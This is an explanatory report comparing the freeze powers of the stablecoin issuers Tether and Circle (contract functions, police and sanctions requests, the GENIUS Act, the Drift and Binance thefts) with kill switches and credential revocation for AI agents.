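# Kill switches for AI agents and the freeze powers of stablecoin issuers

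## What are a stablecoin freeze and an AI kill switch, and why compare them?

A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The company that creates it, called the issuer, holds reserves to back the tokens and redeems the tokens for ordinary money. The two dominant issuers are Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined value of the two tokens above $255 billion in February 2026. Each issuer can freeze its own token in any account without the holder's consent or password, and the holder can then no longer move it.

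An AI kill switch is any standing means of halting a running AI system. Legislators have started to ask for such switches. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, mentions the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026. We can still do little more than guess how people would use these switches and how often they would use them badly. Tether has held a power of roughly this kind since 2017 and has used it publicly.

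### Tokens, addresses and contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly without having to trust one another. They update it by agreeing on the order of transactions. An account on the ledger is an address, and whoever holds the matching secret key can send transactions from it. An address may belong to a person, a business or a program that pools many people's money. Such a program, called a smart contract, is stored on the blockchain and holds or moves tokens by fixed rules.

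USDT is a smart contract. Someone who has 50 USDT has the number 50 beside their address in a table inside Tether's contract. To pay a friend, they send the contract a request to lower their number and raise the friend's. They need only their key to make the request, but the contract's code determines whether it succeeds. Tether can freeze USDT because it wrote that code. For a blockchain's native currency, such as ether on Ethereum, the network's own protocol enforces transfers, with no issuer in between.

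### The USDT freeze, function by function

The Ethereum version of the contract dates from November 2017, and anyone can read it. *Tether USDT smart contract* (rya-sge, 2025) reprints the code with notes. The contract keeps a table of balances and a second table, `isBlackListed`, which holds true or false for every address. Three functions work with this second table, and only the contract's owner can call them.

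`addBlackList` takes an address, sets its blacklist entry to true and records the address in a public log. It does not change the address's balance. The programmers named the input `_evilUser`, but the function checks only that the command came from the contract's owner, not whether the user has done anything wrong.

`removeBlackList` sets the entry back to false. The holder can then move the tokens again.

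`destroyBlackFunds` burns the tokens held by a frozen address, and the contract has no function that reverses this. It first checks that the address is on the blacklist, so a burn can only follow a freeze. Then it reads the balance into a variable named `dirtyFunds`, sets the balance to zero and subtracts the same amount from the total supply.

`transfer`, the function behind every ordinary payment, first checks that the sender is not on the blacklist. If the sender is on it, the transaction fails and no balances change. OpenZeppelin's *Tether Token Audit*, a software security firm's review of an early version of the contract, criticised this layout because the blacklist module enforced nothing itself and programmers had to add the check by hand to each transfer function. The contract on Ethereum has the same layout.

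A USDT freeze blocks only the actions that the programmers wrote checks for. `transfer` checks whether the sender is frozen but not the recipient, so a frozen address can still receive USDT, as *CeFi vs. DeFi* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) pointed out. `transferFrom`, which lets an address spend another holder's tokens with that holder's prior approval, has a less obvious gap. It checks the address that the tokens leave but not the address that gives the order. On a plain reading of the code, a frozen address could still spend someone else's USDT under an earlier approval.

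The owner is a multisignature wallet, which means several key holders must approve an action before it takes effect. BlockSec, a security firm that sells tools for screening addresses, stresses in *Tether destroyBlackFunds* (2026) that no court or regulator can call these functions. A judge who wants tokens frozen has to get Tether to do it. The same owner can call `pause`, which halts every USDT transfer on that blockchain. The scope of Tether's power, meaning how much a stop or freeze reaches, therefore ranges from one address to every address holding USDT on that blockchain.

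Suppose an importer keeps 1,000 USDT at an Ethereum address, and Tether blacklists the address because stolen money has passed through it. The balance stays at 1,000, but when the importer tries to pay a supplier 400, the payment fails. A customer who doesn't know about the freeze then pays the importer 200. The balance rises to 1,200, and the importer can't send any of it. The importer can still send any ether held at the address, because Tether's contract doesn't control ether.

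If Tether later calls `removeBlackList`, the importer can spend all 1,200 USDT. If Tether instead calls `destroyBlackFunds`, it destroys the whole balance, including the customer's 200, because the function has no input for an amount. Tether may then create 1,200 new tokens, a procedure known as burn and reissue. The new tokens go first to Tether's own address, and Tether must transfer them separately to the police or a theft victim. So, as BlockSec warns, a burn on the public record does not show that anyone got money back.

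### How USDC differs

Circle's blacklist is similar, but Circle divided the powers differently. Its published design document for USDC assigns freezing to a "blacklister", pausing to a "pauser", and creating and destroying tokens to "minters". Circle controls the addresses behind all these roles, so the division protects against a stolen key or a careless employee more than against Circle itself.

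An address frozen by USDC's issuer can neither send nor receive USDC. In the importer's case, the customer's payment of 200 would have failed, so the customer would have kept the money and seen that something was wrong. The frozen address also cannot initiate a transfer of someone else's tokens, so USDC does not have the gap found in USDT's `transferFrom`.

The larger difference is that USDC has no equivalent of `destroyBlackFunds`. A minter can burn only tokens that it owns. Circle can freeze the importer's 1,000 USDC forever, but the published design gives it no way to destroy them and give their value to someone else. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), in *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, reports that Circle obeyed a Wisconsin court's order to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC, then received a warrant to invalidate those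 tokens and send new ones to the sheriff. Circle said it could not do so, and prosecutors charged it with disobeying the court.

That answer describes the current code, which Circle can change because it built USDC with replaceable program logic. A tracing expert who spoke to ICIJ made the same point. There may also be a workaround that requires no burn. In November 2026 the US Justice Department was seeking $1.17 billion in frozen USDC after a theft from the crypto exchange Binance. According to *Circle Could Mint $1.17B in USDC After Binance Hack* (2026), Circle cannot move the original tokens but could create new ones worth the same amount.

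Tether grants some police requests for freezes without a court order, whereas Circle says it freezes only when an authority legally compels it.

### Agents, kill switches and revocation

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, accounts or money with little human involvement. According to Perez, an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot because it has direct access to tools, so an agent with a browser, a file system or a payment account can take an action that a chatbot could only describe.

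Running an agent usually involves at least two parties. The provider runs the AI model the agent depends on, and the deployer puts the agent to work. If a travel agency builds a booking agent on another company's model, the agency is the deployer and the other company is the provider. One firm can be both. If the model is open-weight, meaning its files are public, the deployer can run everything on its own hardware, and then no outside provider can cut the agent off.

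Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it suggests a red button and a machine that is either on or off, which turns a question about authority and evidence into one about engineering. A simpler problem is that much of what people can do to an agent leaves its software running. Revocation means withdrawing an agent's credentials, permissions or access, whether or not its software stops. Perez's list of ways to interrupt a system includes cancelling its identity and authorisations, removing its tools, and using controls built into the hardware.

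Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy electric motors. The agent's software runs on the manufacturer's server and calls a provider's model at each step. The agent has a login to the purchasing system and a company payment card. It finds a cheaper supplier, cancels the standing order with the old supplier and orders 500 motors from the new one. Before it can book the freight, the provider's monitoring flags the account as suspicious, and the provider disables the manufacturer's access key.

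The software keeps running but gets no more replies from the model, so the work stops. The new order is still in place and the old one has been cancelled, but nobody has arranged to collect the motors. If the manufacturer had instead cancelled the card and the login, the agent could have kept getting replies from the model and planning, but it could not have bought anything. In both cases some of the disruption falls on the suppliers, although neither of them dealt with the provider.

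A freeze is more like revocation than an off switch. Tether removes the importer's ability to send USDT from the address but leaves other abilities intact. It does not close the address or shut down the importer's computer.

### Why the comparison is worth making

A stablecoin freeze and an AI kill switch both let a private company remotely disable something that other people rely on. Holders of USDT use it for savings and wages, and if Tether freezes their tokens, they can only ask it to lift the freeze. A deployer that uses an AI agent for its purchasing depends on the agent's provider in much the same way. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) describe the issuers' power as highly responsive but discretionary, and they expect the discretion to trouble people who treat stablecoins as neutral money.

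Holders of either power must also act quickly. After the Binance theft in late October 2026, Tether and Circle froze about $2.4 billion within hours, according to *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026). *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives the split as $823 million in USDC and more than 1.5 billion USDT. An issuer that waits for certainty will probably freeze addresses that are already empty. Overseers have as little time to stop an AI agent that is emptying an account or deleting files.

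A hasty freeze often harms people other than its target. Daodu adds that not all the wallets in the Binance freezes belonged to the hackers. In an earlier case, a sealed civil lawsuit in New York led Circle to freeze the wallets of 16 businesses. AMLBot, another seller of screening tools, reports in *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* that one of those wallets was the contract of a bridge, a service that carries tokens between blockchains. Freezing an address that pools money affects all of the pool's users, including the honest ones.

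Something similar has already happened with AI. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The freeze record is useful because each freeze leaves a dated entry on a public ledger, so outsiders can count them. Wu and colleagues used these entries to reconstruct freezes of USDT and USDC on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025, covering more than $1.5 billion. BlockSec counted 4,163 addresses that Tether froze on Ethereum and Tron, another blockchain, in 2025 alone.

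No comparable ledger exists for AI. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incident reports to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. Perez kept 1,213 of the reports and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Because these are reports of harm, they provide little information about stops that prevented harm or were ordered by mistake.

The ledger shows when a freeze took effect and the amount frozen, but not who requested it, what evidence they had or how long the issuer took to act. Wu and colleagues note that they cannot observe when the issuer made its internal decision. The ledger also doesn't explain why an issuer lifted a freeze, which may be to correct a mistake, end a test or follow a settlement with the holder. Researchers have to look for the reasons in court files, company statements and complaints from holders, which cover far fewer cases than the ledger does.

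The first of this report's four questions is who decides to freeze a stablecoin or stop an AI agent. On the blockchain, the issuer always makes the freeze, but it may be responding to a detective, a sanctions office, a judge or a private litigant. An agent's provider, its deployer and a government may all claim the right to stop it.

The next question is how fast the power works. The answer depends heavily on whether timing starts at the theft, the report of it, or the order to freeze.

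How often the holders of the power get it wrong also matters. In this report, a wrongful freeze is one that the stated grounds or the law did not justify, including a freeze of bystanders' assets. A count of complaints can't show how often freezes are wrongful unless the total number of freezes is also known.

The last question is who benefits from the power. Capture means using a power to serve its holder, a government, or a private party instead of its stated purpose, and it does not always look like abuse. In a letter quoted by ICIJ, New York prosecutors accuse Circle of preferring to freeze stolen tokens without returning their value, because Circle keeps earning interest on the reserves behind them.

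## Who decides that a stablecoin is frozen, and on what grounds?

The issuer carries out every freeze, but sometimes a court orders it to freeze a particular address. A freeze is discretionary if the issuer makes it without a court order, either on its own judgment or because an official asked. Tether routinely makes discretionary freezes. Circle says it freezes only when legally compelled, but its published terms allow discretionary freezes too.

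### Requests from police

Most of Tether's freezes seem to begin with an investigator at an agency such as the FBI or Europol, who traces money to an address and writes to Tether. Tether has not published a step-by-step policy, so BlockSec reconstructed the practice from the company's statements and the pattern of its freezes. Tether checks that the request comes from the agency's official email domain and cites legal grounds. It does not require a court order, and in urgent cases it has acted on an informal email and accepted the formal documents later.

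Those checks establish who is asking but do much less to show that the address belongs to a criminal. BlockSec describes no standard of proof comparable to the probable cause a US judge must find before signing a search warrant. Tether appears to trust that the agency has weighed the evidence.

On Tron, one of Tether's key holders submits the freeze and another confirms it. Nobody warns the person whose USDT is being frozen, so they can't object beforehand, and they may not learn much afterwards. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide for these people by the law firm EMM Legal, describes them as working in an information void. Its first advice is to find out where the freeze came from, because that determines whether to argue with Tether, the police or a sanctions office.

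BlockSec reports that Tether handled more than 900 police requests over three years, about 460 of them from US agencies. It says Tether was working with more than 275 agencies in 59 jurisdictions. By November 2026, Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, was claiming more than 360 agencies in 73 countries, according to the Korean news report *AI 쓴 사기 조직, 수익성 4.5배…체이널리시스·트론·테더 DCTF 가동* (Chae, 2026). Courts in these countries differ greatly in how closely they supervise the police, but BlockSec describes a single test for all requests.

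### Sanctions lists

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps a list of people and organisations whose property Americans must block. Some entries include blockchain addresses. Since December 2023 Tether has frozen any address on the list without waiting for a request, starting with all 161 listed at the time. NewsBTC's *Tether Freezes USDT in 131 TRON Wallets Under Updated OFAC Sanctions* (2026) describes a more recent batch.

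When OFAC lists an address, it effectively makes the decision to freeze. Tether only has to match addresses and asks for no proof beyond the listing. The holder gets no private warning but can look up the public entry and see which authority to challenge. Tether also coordinates with OFAC more directly, and EMM Legal mentions a freeze of over $344 million in April 2026 that Tether arranged with OFAC and US police.

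Circle must follow the same sanctions list. Its *USDC Terms* bar anyone under sanctions from holding the token, citing the company's legal obligations. Legal compulsion, as Circle uses the term, therefore includes decisions by Treasury officials as well as judges, so a person can lose the use of their USDC without a court reviewing the case.

### The issuer's own intelligence

Tether also looks for addresses to freeze. In 2024 it set up the T3 Financial Crime Unit with Tron, the blockchain that carries over half of all USDT, and TRM Labs, a firm that traces crypto payments. BlockSec reports that by October 2025 the unit had frozen more than $300 million across 23 jurisdictions, sometimes before receiving a formal police request.

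The evidence in these cases comes mostly from analysts who trace tokens from a known theft or scam and infer who controls the addresses along the way. EMM Legal warns that monitoring software can flag an address merely because it is close to illicit money, so a legitimate exchange or company treasury may be blacklisted. The same key holders approve the freeze, and no outside official has to agree.

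It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether Tether acted on its own initiative. BlockSec says Tether "proactively" froze 17 addresses linked to Hamas before the authorities released the corresponding seizure orders. The ledger would look the same whether Tether found the addresses itself or an official told it about an order that was not yet public.

On November 12, 2026, Tether and Tron announced a second body, the Digital Crime Task Force, with the tracing firm Chainalysis. It takes tips and freeze requests directly from police, and its founders want to find criminal money before victims report a loss. Ardoino argued that criminals using AI now move too fast for anyone to wait for a report. Chae relays an objection from Bitcoin.com News that the announcement contained no independently verified results. Acting before a victim comes forward also means Tether has less evidence that a crime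 took place.

*Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026), a white paper for businesses, reports that Tether's terms allow the company to freeze tokens when the law requires it or when the company considers it prudent. A holder would find it difficult to show that a freeze fell outside those terms.

### Court orders

In Tether's case, a court usually gets involved after the freeze, when someone wants to take the money. BlockSec finds that Tether typically needs a court order before it burns frozen tokens and reissues them to a government. In the United States, the order usually comes through civil forfeiture, a lawsuit in which the government claims the property itself. In June 2025, for example, federal prosecutors filed a complaint to seize about $225 million in USDT that they linked to investment fraud. A judge therefore reviews the evidence, but by then the holder may have been without the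 money for months.

Under its *Stablecoin Access Denial Policy*, Circle blocks an address to comply with a law, a regulation, or an order from a US court, a recognised US authority or another government body with jurisdiction over Circle. The court or agency judges the evidence, and Circle carries out the order.

Circle's policy reserves the right to object to blocking an address that pools many people's money, but only if Circle finds that the block would threaten the stablecoin. Harm to the pool's other users is not enough by itself. The policy also does not commit Circle to telling holders about a block or the grounds for it. If the court has sealed the case, as in the New York lawsuit that affected 16 businesses, holders may be unable to find out from the court either.

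### Does Circle freeze only when the law compels it?

Circle explained its position most fully on April 10, 2026, after critics attacked it for not freezing USDC stolen from the trading platform Drift. In Circle's *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026), an executive wrote that the company uses its freeze power "only when we are legally compelled by an appropriate authority". Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, took the same position. Fortune (2026) reports that he called it a "moral quandary" for a private company to freeze users' money at its own discretion.

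Circle's access denial policy also allows it to block an address without a legal order if it determines, "in its sole discretion", that not doing so would threaten the security, integrity or reliability of the stablecoin's network. The policy's example is a thief who steals one of the keys that create USDC and issues unauthorised tokens. That is a narrow case, and few people would want Circle to wait for a judge.

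The USDC terms go further. Circle reserves the right to block addresses and, for addresses in its custody, to freeze USDC that it determines "in its sole discretion" may be associated with illegal activity or a breach of the terms. A later sentence says Circle may also have to freeze USDC under a legal order, so the discretionary power evidently doesn't require one. Blocking isn't limited to addresses in Circle's custody, but it's unclear whether the "sole discretion" wording applies to blocking as well as freezing.

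Circle applies these terms to everyone who holds USDC, including people who have no account with it and whom it does not regard as customers. A separate user agreement covers account holders and lets Circle suspend their accounts in its "sole and absolute discretion", according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*.

The limit described in the April statement is company practice, and Circle could abandon it at any time without breaking its terms. This doesn't prove that Circle has frozen anyone's tokens on suspicion alone, since companies often reserve powers they don't intend to use.

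Circle also discloses less than it once did about who approves a block. In 2020, a consortium called Centre governed USDC, and a majority of its board had to vote for any blacklisting (cryptonewz, 2020). The board included executives from Circle and the exchange Coinbase, and the chief legal officer of a food company. The current policy requires no such vote and names no person or committee that must approve a block.

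### What US law requires

The US *GENIUS Act* (2025), which takes effect on January 18, 2027, allows a company to issue a payment stablecoin in the United States only if it has the technical ability to comply with any "lawful order" and does comply. The order must be a final and valid requirement under federal law, issued by a court or by a federal agency acting within its powers, that directs the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of stablecoins. It must also identify the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal as the law provides.

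A final order from a federal judge that names the address of the importer from the earlier example is a lawful order. An FBI agent's email or a German police letter asking for the same freeze is not. An order to freeze "every address connected with the theft" would probably fail because it isn't specific enough. On a plain reading, a state judge's order under state law also falls outside the definition, although it may bind the issuer in other ways. The word "final" leaves some doubt about whether short emergency orders qualify.

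Most of the requests that Tether grants would therefore not count as lawful orders. The definition sets out which orders an issuer must obey, but doesn't forbid it to grant other police requests voluntarily. It also doesn't set a standard of proof or require notice to the holder, though other laws may impose these requirements for particular kinds of order.

Congress dealt with foreign issuers such as Tether indirectly, by barring exchanges and similar businesses from offering a foreign stablecoin in the United States unless its issuer can and will obey lawful orders. These orders can include burning tokens, which could be a problem for Circle. To burn someone else's tokens, it would have to change its code, or else persuade the court to accept a substitute.

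Another part of the Act may lead issuers to use more of their own judgment. It requires them to have the tools and procedures to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law. This duty isn't limited to transactions named in an order, so someone has to recognise the other violations.

Regulators are issuing the detailed rules in stages. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued its final rule in October 2026. The rule covers matters such as reserves and redemption and leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

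The Treasury had proposed rules on those two subjects on April 8. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* explains that issuers would generally have to identify only the customers who deal with them directly, but would also have to be able to block unlawful transactions on the secondary market, where everyone else transfers the tokens. An issuer would therefore need the power to freeze the tokens of people it has no duty to identify. The public had until June 9, 2026 to comment, and the Treasury proposed that the final rule take effect 12 months after it is issued. On that timetable, the rule cannot bind issuers before the middle of 2027.

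### Legal protection for freezing early

An issuer that freezes tokens without an order risks a lawsuit from the holder. Waiting carries less legal risk, at least on paper, because Circle's terms disclaim any duty to trace where a user's USDC came from. Circle wants Congress to change this balance with a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it acts within set conditions. The April statement presents the idea in general terms. *Drift Drops Circle* (2026), a blog post from the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz, reports that Allaire has asked for the CLARITY Act, a crypto-market bill, to include protection specifically for preventive freezes by issuers.

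The White House had proposed something similar in July 2025. CryptoSlate's *The US said no to CBDCs* describes its proposal for a "hold law", which would protect institutions that voluntarily hold assets briefly while they investigate suspected theft or fraud.

Circle's request is in tension with its April statement, which rejects a system in which private companies decide unilaterally who loses access to their assets. A voluntary hold is such a decision, even if it lasts only a few days. A safe harbour would also shift some of the cost of mistakes from issuers to the holders whose assets they freeze. If an issuer froze an innocent company's payroll and the law protected the issuer, the company might have nobody to sue. How serious this is depends partly on the maximum length of a hold and the evidence an issuer must have before starting one.

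There is a case against wide discretion even if issuers aren't malicious. CryptoSlate's *Crypto censorship resistance is questioned as major fight breaks out* observes that the power that stops a thief can also stop a protester, or a business that the issuer finds inconvenient. Tether already freezes tokens on its own judgment without the safe harbour that Circle is asking for, so the lack of one evidently hasn't deterred every issuer.

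### How much the two companies have frozen

Tether froze 7,268 addresses holding $3.29 billion from 2023 to 2025, according to BlockSec. MEXC, a crypto exchange that republishes news, reports that Circle had frozen about $110 million across fewer than 500 addresses before the Binance theft. Tether froze roughly 30 times as much money in those three years as Circle had in total. USDT is only two to three times as large as USDC, so size explains little of the gap. Tether's willingness to act without an order probably explains a good deal of it, and criminals' preference for USDT on Tron, where fees are low, may too.

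Both totals grew quickly in 2026. Around the middle of the year, EMM Legal counted 4,858 addresses and $2.24 billion frozen by Tether over the previous 12 months. Tether's own running total rose from about $4.2 billion in February to over $7 billion in November, and the freezes after the Binance theft probably account for more than half of that increase. Circle's total grew by a larger proportion. Chowdhary puts the USDC frozen after the same theft at $823 million, more than seven times everything Circle had frozen before.

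Most of the address counts come, directly or through citations, from companies that read the public ledgers and sell compliance tools. These companies have a commercial interest in making freezes sound frightening, but their counts are fairly trustworthy because anyone can repeat them. BlockSec's $3.29 billion, plus a $182 million freeze it reports for January 2026, comes to about $3.47 billion, very close to the $3.5 billion Tether claimed in February for the period since 2023. The companies' explanations of *why* Tether froze an address deserve more caution.

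The number of frozen addresses is also not the number of people affected. Of the 4,163 addresses that Tether froze in 2025, 1,404 held no USDT when they were frozen, while 275 held three quarters of the money. Tether froze 1,158 of the addresses in July, and over the year it froze the most on Saturdays and hardly any on Sundays. BlockSec suggests that staff may process requests in batches. If so, each address may get less scrutiny than one would expect from the requirement for several approvals.

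### How many freezes have publicly known grounds

Wu and colleagues tried to match frozen Ethereum addresses with public records up to August 2025. They compared the addresses with OFAC's list and then searched CourtListener, a database of US court records. They also looked for addresses that repeatedly sent zero-value transfers. Scammers do this to plant a lookalike address in a victim's payment history, hoping the victim will later copy it by mistake.

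| What the researchers found | USDT addresses | USDC addresses |
|---|---|---|
| On OFAC's list | 26 (1.3%) | 15 (12.2%) |
| In a public court case | 121 (6.1%) | 18 (14.6%) |
| Behaviour typical of phishing | 431 (21.7%) | 30 (24.4%) |
| None of these | 1,412 (71.0%) | 60 (48.8%) |
| Total | 1,990 | 123 |

The researchers could tie about 7% of the frozen USDT addresses and 27% of the frozen USDC addresses to a sanctions listing or a lawsuit. They inferred the phishing label from behaviour. Phishing is a plausible reason for a freeze, but nobody outside the issuer can confirm that it was the actual one.

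The totals leave out many frozen addresses. Wu and colleagues started with 2,418 frozen addresses for USDT and 341 for USDC, then removed those that the issuer had later unfrozen, those that had never held the token, and shared services such as exchanges' collection addresses. This removed almost two thirds of the USDC addresses. Some of the shared services were mixers, which pool many users' coins to hide where they came from, and OFAC has sanctioned at least one, Tornado Cash. The true share of USDC freezes with a public ground could therefore be higher or lower than 27%. For USDT, the bigger gap is that the study does not cover Tron, where Tether made 84% of its 2025 freezes.

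Even where there is no public record, an issuer may have acted on a request or order from an authority. Police rarely publish their requests, judges seal some cases, and the researchers did not search foreign courts. If Circle's account of its practice is right, some authority compelled it to freeze the other 90 USDC addresses in the table, and outsiders cannot find the orders. In its policy, Circle promises to regularly publish a list of blocked addresses and the amounts in them, but it does not promise to publish the grounds for blocking them. Anyone can already read the addresses and amounts on the blockchain.

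## Do freezes arrive in time?

A freeze secures only the tokens still at the address when it takes effect. If a thief moves 10 million USDT out of an address a minute before Tether blacklists it, the freeze saves none of that money. The number of addresses an issuer freezes is therefore a poor guide to how much money it saves.

### Empty addresses and large balances

Of the addresses that Tether froze in 2025, 1,404 (33.7%) were already empty, and another 308 held $100 or less. BlockSec concludes that criminals are often faster than the blacklist. It also reports that the holders of 54% of blacklisted addresses had already moved most of their funds.

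These percentages count addresses rather than money, and thieves usually pass money through several addresses, so 33.7% is not a failure rate. Suppose a thief sends 10 million USDT through ten addresses in a row, and Tether freezes all ten while the money sits in the last. Nine of the ten are empty, but Tether has frozen all the money. If the thief instead uses a single address and Tether freezes it with 100,000 USDT left, 99% of the money is gone even though no frozen address is empty.

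Tether also has reasons to freeze an empty address. BlockSec suggests it does this to stop criminals from reusing the address. A frozen address can also still receive USDT, so if anyone, including an accomplice, later pays into it by mistake, the money will be stuck.

At the other end of the scale, 275 addresses (6.6%) held 75.2% of the $1.26 billion that Tether froze that year, and just 18 of them held $313 million. These figures don't show whether the freezes were quick, since Tether may have caught a large balance within minutes or the holder may have left it untouched for months. The 75.2% is also a share of what Tether froze, not of what criminals had, so it doesn't show how much got away.

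The number of addresses Tether freezes in a day can be a poor guide to the amount of money it freezes, as two days described in DailyCoin's *Inside Tether's Freeze Machine* show. On July 12, 2025, Tether froze 796 addresses holding $1.99 million in total, or about $2,500 each. On April 23, 2026, it froze only 18 addresses, but they held $348.85 million, about 175 times as much. Nearly all of that was in two addresses that US authorities had asked about.

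A real success rate would compare the money frozen with the money that passed through, and would measure time from when someone first alerted the issuer. The ledger doesn't record when that happened. Individual thefts with known timelines are better evidence, although they are the thefts that attracted the most attention.

### The cost of a second approval

Tether requires several key holders to approve a freeze. This protects USDT owners against a rogue employee, a stolen key or a mistyped address, but it also delays the freeze. On Tron, up to 44 minutes have passed between the first approval and the second. BlockSec, citing the news site Cointelegraph, says more than $78 million in illicit USDT was moved out during such gaps.

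That is a small sum beside the $3.29 billion Tether froze from 2023 to 2025. It also probably overstates the losses caused by the second approval, since some of those holders would have moved their money anyway. Still, the safeguard may have left victims of those thefts with nothing to recover.

### The Drift theft

Drift is a trading platform on the Solana blockchain where people bet on crypto prices and lend out tokens for interest. The Defiant's *Circle's Impossible 230M USDC Choice* reports that attackers spent six months posing as a trading firm and deposited over $1 million to look credible. They tricked members of the committee that controlled the platform into signing away control. On April 1, 2026, they took about $285 million in less than 20 minutes. Several tracing firms have linked the attackers to North Korea.

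Moving the stolen assets out of reach took much longer. The attackers swapped them for USDC and moved about $232 million of it to Ethereum through Circle's own bridge, in more than 100 transfers. There they exchanged the USDC for ether, which no issuer can freeze. Circle did not freeze any of the USDC on the way.

The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the law firm Gibbs Mura filed for Drift's users gives a timeline of the attack. It began at about 11:15 a.m. New York time. An hour later, a well-known crypto investor publicly asked someone from Circle to get in touch about a possible large theft. At 12:45 p.m. an executive at another bridge company decided to disable its connection to Solana. Drift warned its users at 2:10 p.m. and confirmed the attack at 2:58 p.m. The attackers finished moving the USDC about eight hours after they began, though The Defiant reports that the transfers took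 six hours. Meanwhile Ondo Finance froze $537,000 of a different token that it issues.

On the plaintiffs' timeline, Circle had about seven hours to act after the first public alarm and four after Drift's confirmation. The plaintiffs also allege that Drift contacted Circle directly. But they don't say how much USDC had already left at each hour, so we can't calculate from their account how much a freeze at 1 p.m. or 3 p.m. would have saved. They also don't say that any court or agency told Circle to freeze the tokens that day, and Circle's stated policy made a freeze depend on such an instruction.

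ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen crypto, followed the transfers as they happened. Two days later, Gizmodo (2026) reported, ZachXBT published a list of fifteen cases since 2022 in which Circle had allegedly done little about illicit funds totaling more than $420 million. The plaintiffs repeat two other allegations: that Circle refused to freeze USDC from a $13 million theft despite pleas from police, and that in 2025 it let a thief move $61 million over its bridge and blacklisted the wallet a month later.

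One critic compiled the $420 million total from cases the critic selected. If the total includes all $232 million from Drift, that theft makes up more than half of it. The total is closer to an upper limit on what Circle could have saved than to an estimate, because even a prompt freeze would have missed some of the money.

On April 16, Tether and its partners offered Drift a recovery package of up to $147.5 million, on condition that the platform switch from USDC to USDT. Tether thus gained a customer because USDC's issuer had refused to act. The package, made up of grants and a credit line tied to Drift's revenue, may eventually repay users, but with new money rather than the stolen tokens.

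### Circle's defence and the lawsuit

Circle defended itself by citing the policy described earlier, that it freezes only when the law compels it. In its statement of April 10, Circle added that no laws authorise faster action, though the tools for it exist, and that "the power to freeze is also the power to chill". It suggested that trading platforms build circuit breakers, which halt activity automatically under set conditions, so that safety doesn't depend on the issuer alone.

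Critics pointed out that Circle had frozen the wallets of 16 businesses nine days before the theft. The different treatment fits Circle's rule, since a court was involved in the earlier case. But the rule is flawed, because it means a private lawsuit can stop a company's payments while a nine-figure theft goes through.

On April 14 Joshua McCollum, a Drift user who had lost crypto worth about $23,500, sued Circle in a federal court in Massachusetts. He accused Circle of negligence and of aiding and abetting conversion, which means taking control of someone else's property. Gibbs Mura's *Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) names seven plaintiffs. In June Circle asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that accusations of inaction are not enough to support the claims (Price, 2026, *Circle Says It's Not Liable To Crypto Users For Drift Hack*). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby,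 filed a brief supporting Circle, and its *McCollum v. Circle Internet Group, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The plaintiffs' lawyers still described the case as active in late November.

How we judge Circle depends largely on whether it only failed to act or also helped the thieves. When someone uses its bridge, the bridge destroys their USDC on the first blockchain, a Circle service verifies this and signs a certificate, and the bridge then creates new USDC on the second blockchain. The Defiant argues that Circle was therefore repeatedly issuing new tokens to the thieves. Circle's supporters can reply that the service is automatic and treated these transfers like any others, so Circle never decided to help the thieves.

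### The Binance freezes

Circle behaved very differently on October 29, when attackers began emptying Binance's wallets just after 4 p.m. New York time. At 4:38 p.m., Taylor Monahan, a researcher with the security group SEAL, suspected a theft and contacted Tether, according to Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026). Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), drawing on the tracing firm TRM Labs, reports that Tether froze 971 million USDT at 5:01 p.m. and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later.

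Tether acted 23 minutes after the warning, including the time for any internal approvals, but nearly an hour after the theft began. The attackers took most of the money in about 20 minutes, so a freeze that late could not have prevented the theft. The issuers did catch a large part of the money soon after it left. By TRM's count, various companies had stopped $2.7 billion of the $6.36 billion by that evening, or about 42%.

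*Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that both issuers were responding to requests from Binance and the US government. It describes Circle as having previously waited for a court order. A government request may or may not be legally binding, so it's unclear whether Circle changed its policy or officials simply reached the company faster. A court order later covered the frozen USDC too, according to *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (Thompson, 2026).

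Much of the frozen money has yet to reach its owner. US authorities say that more than $2.9 billion has been "frozen, seized or returned", a total that combines three different outcomes. Stone's *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* (2026) reports that the Justice Department filed its claim to the frozen USDC in a Washington court on November 23. Binance had also obtained an Abu Dhabi court order. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports that the court told 18 firms, including Circle, to keep the stolen tokens frozen, with a further hearing set for December 1. The firms holding the assets had wanted a formal legal basis before returning them, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026), a machine-written news report.

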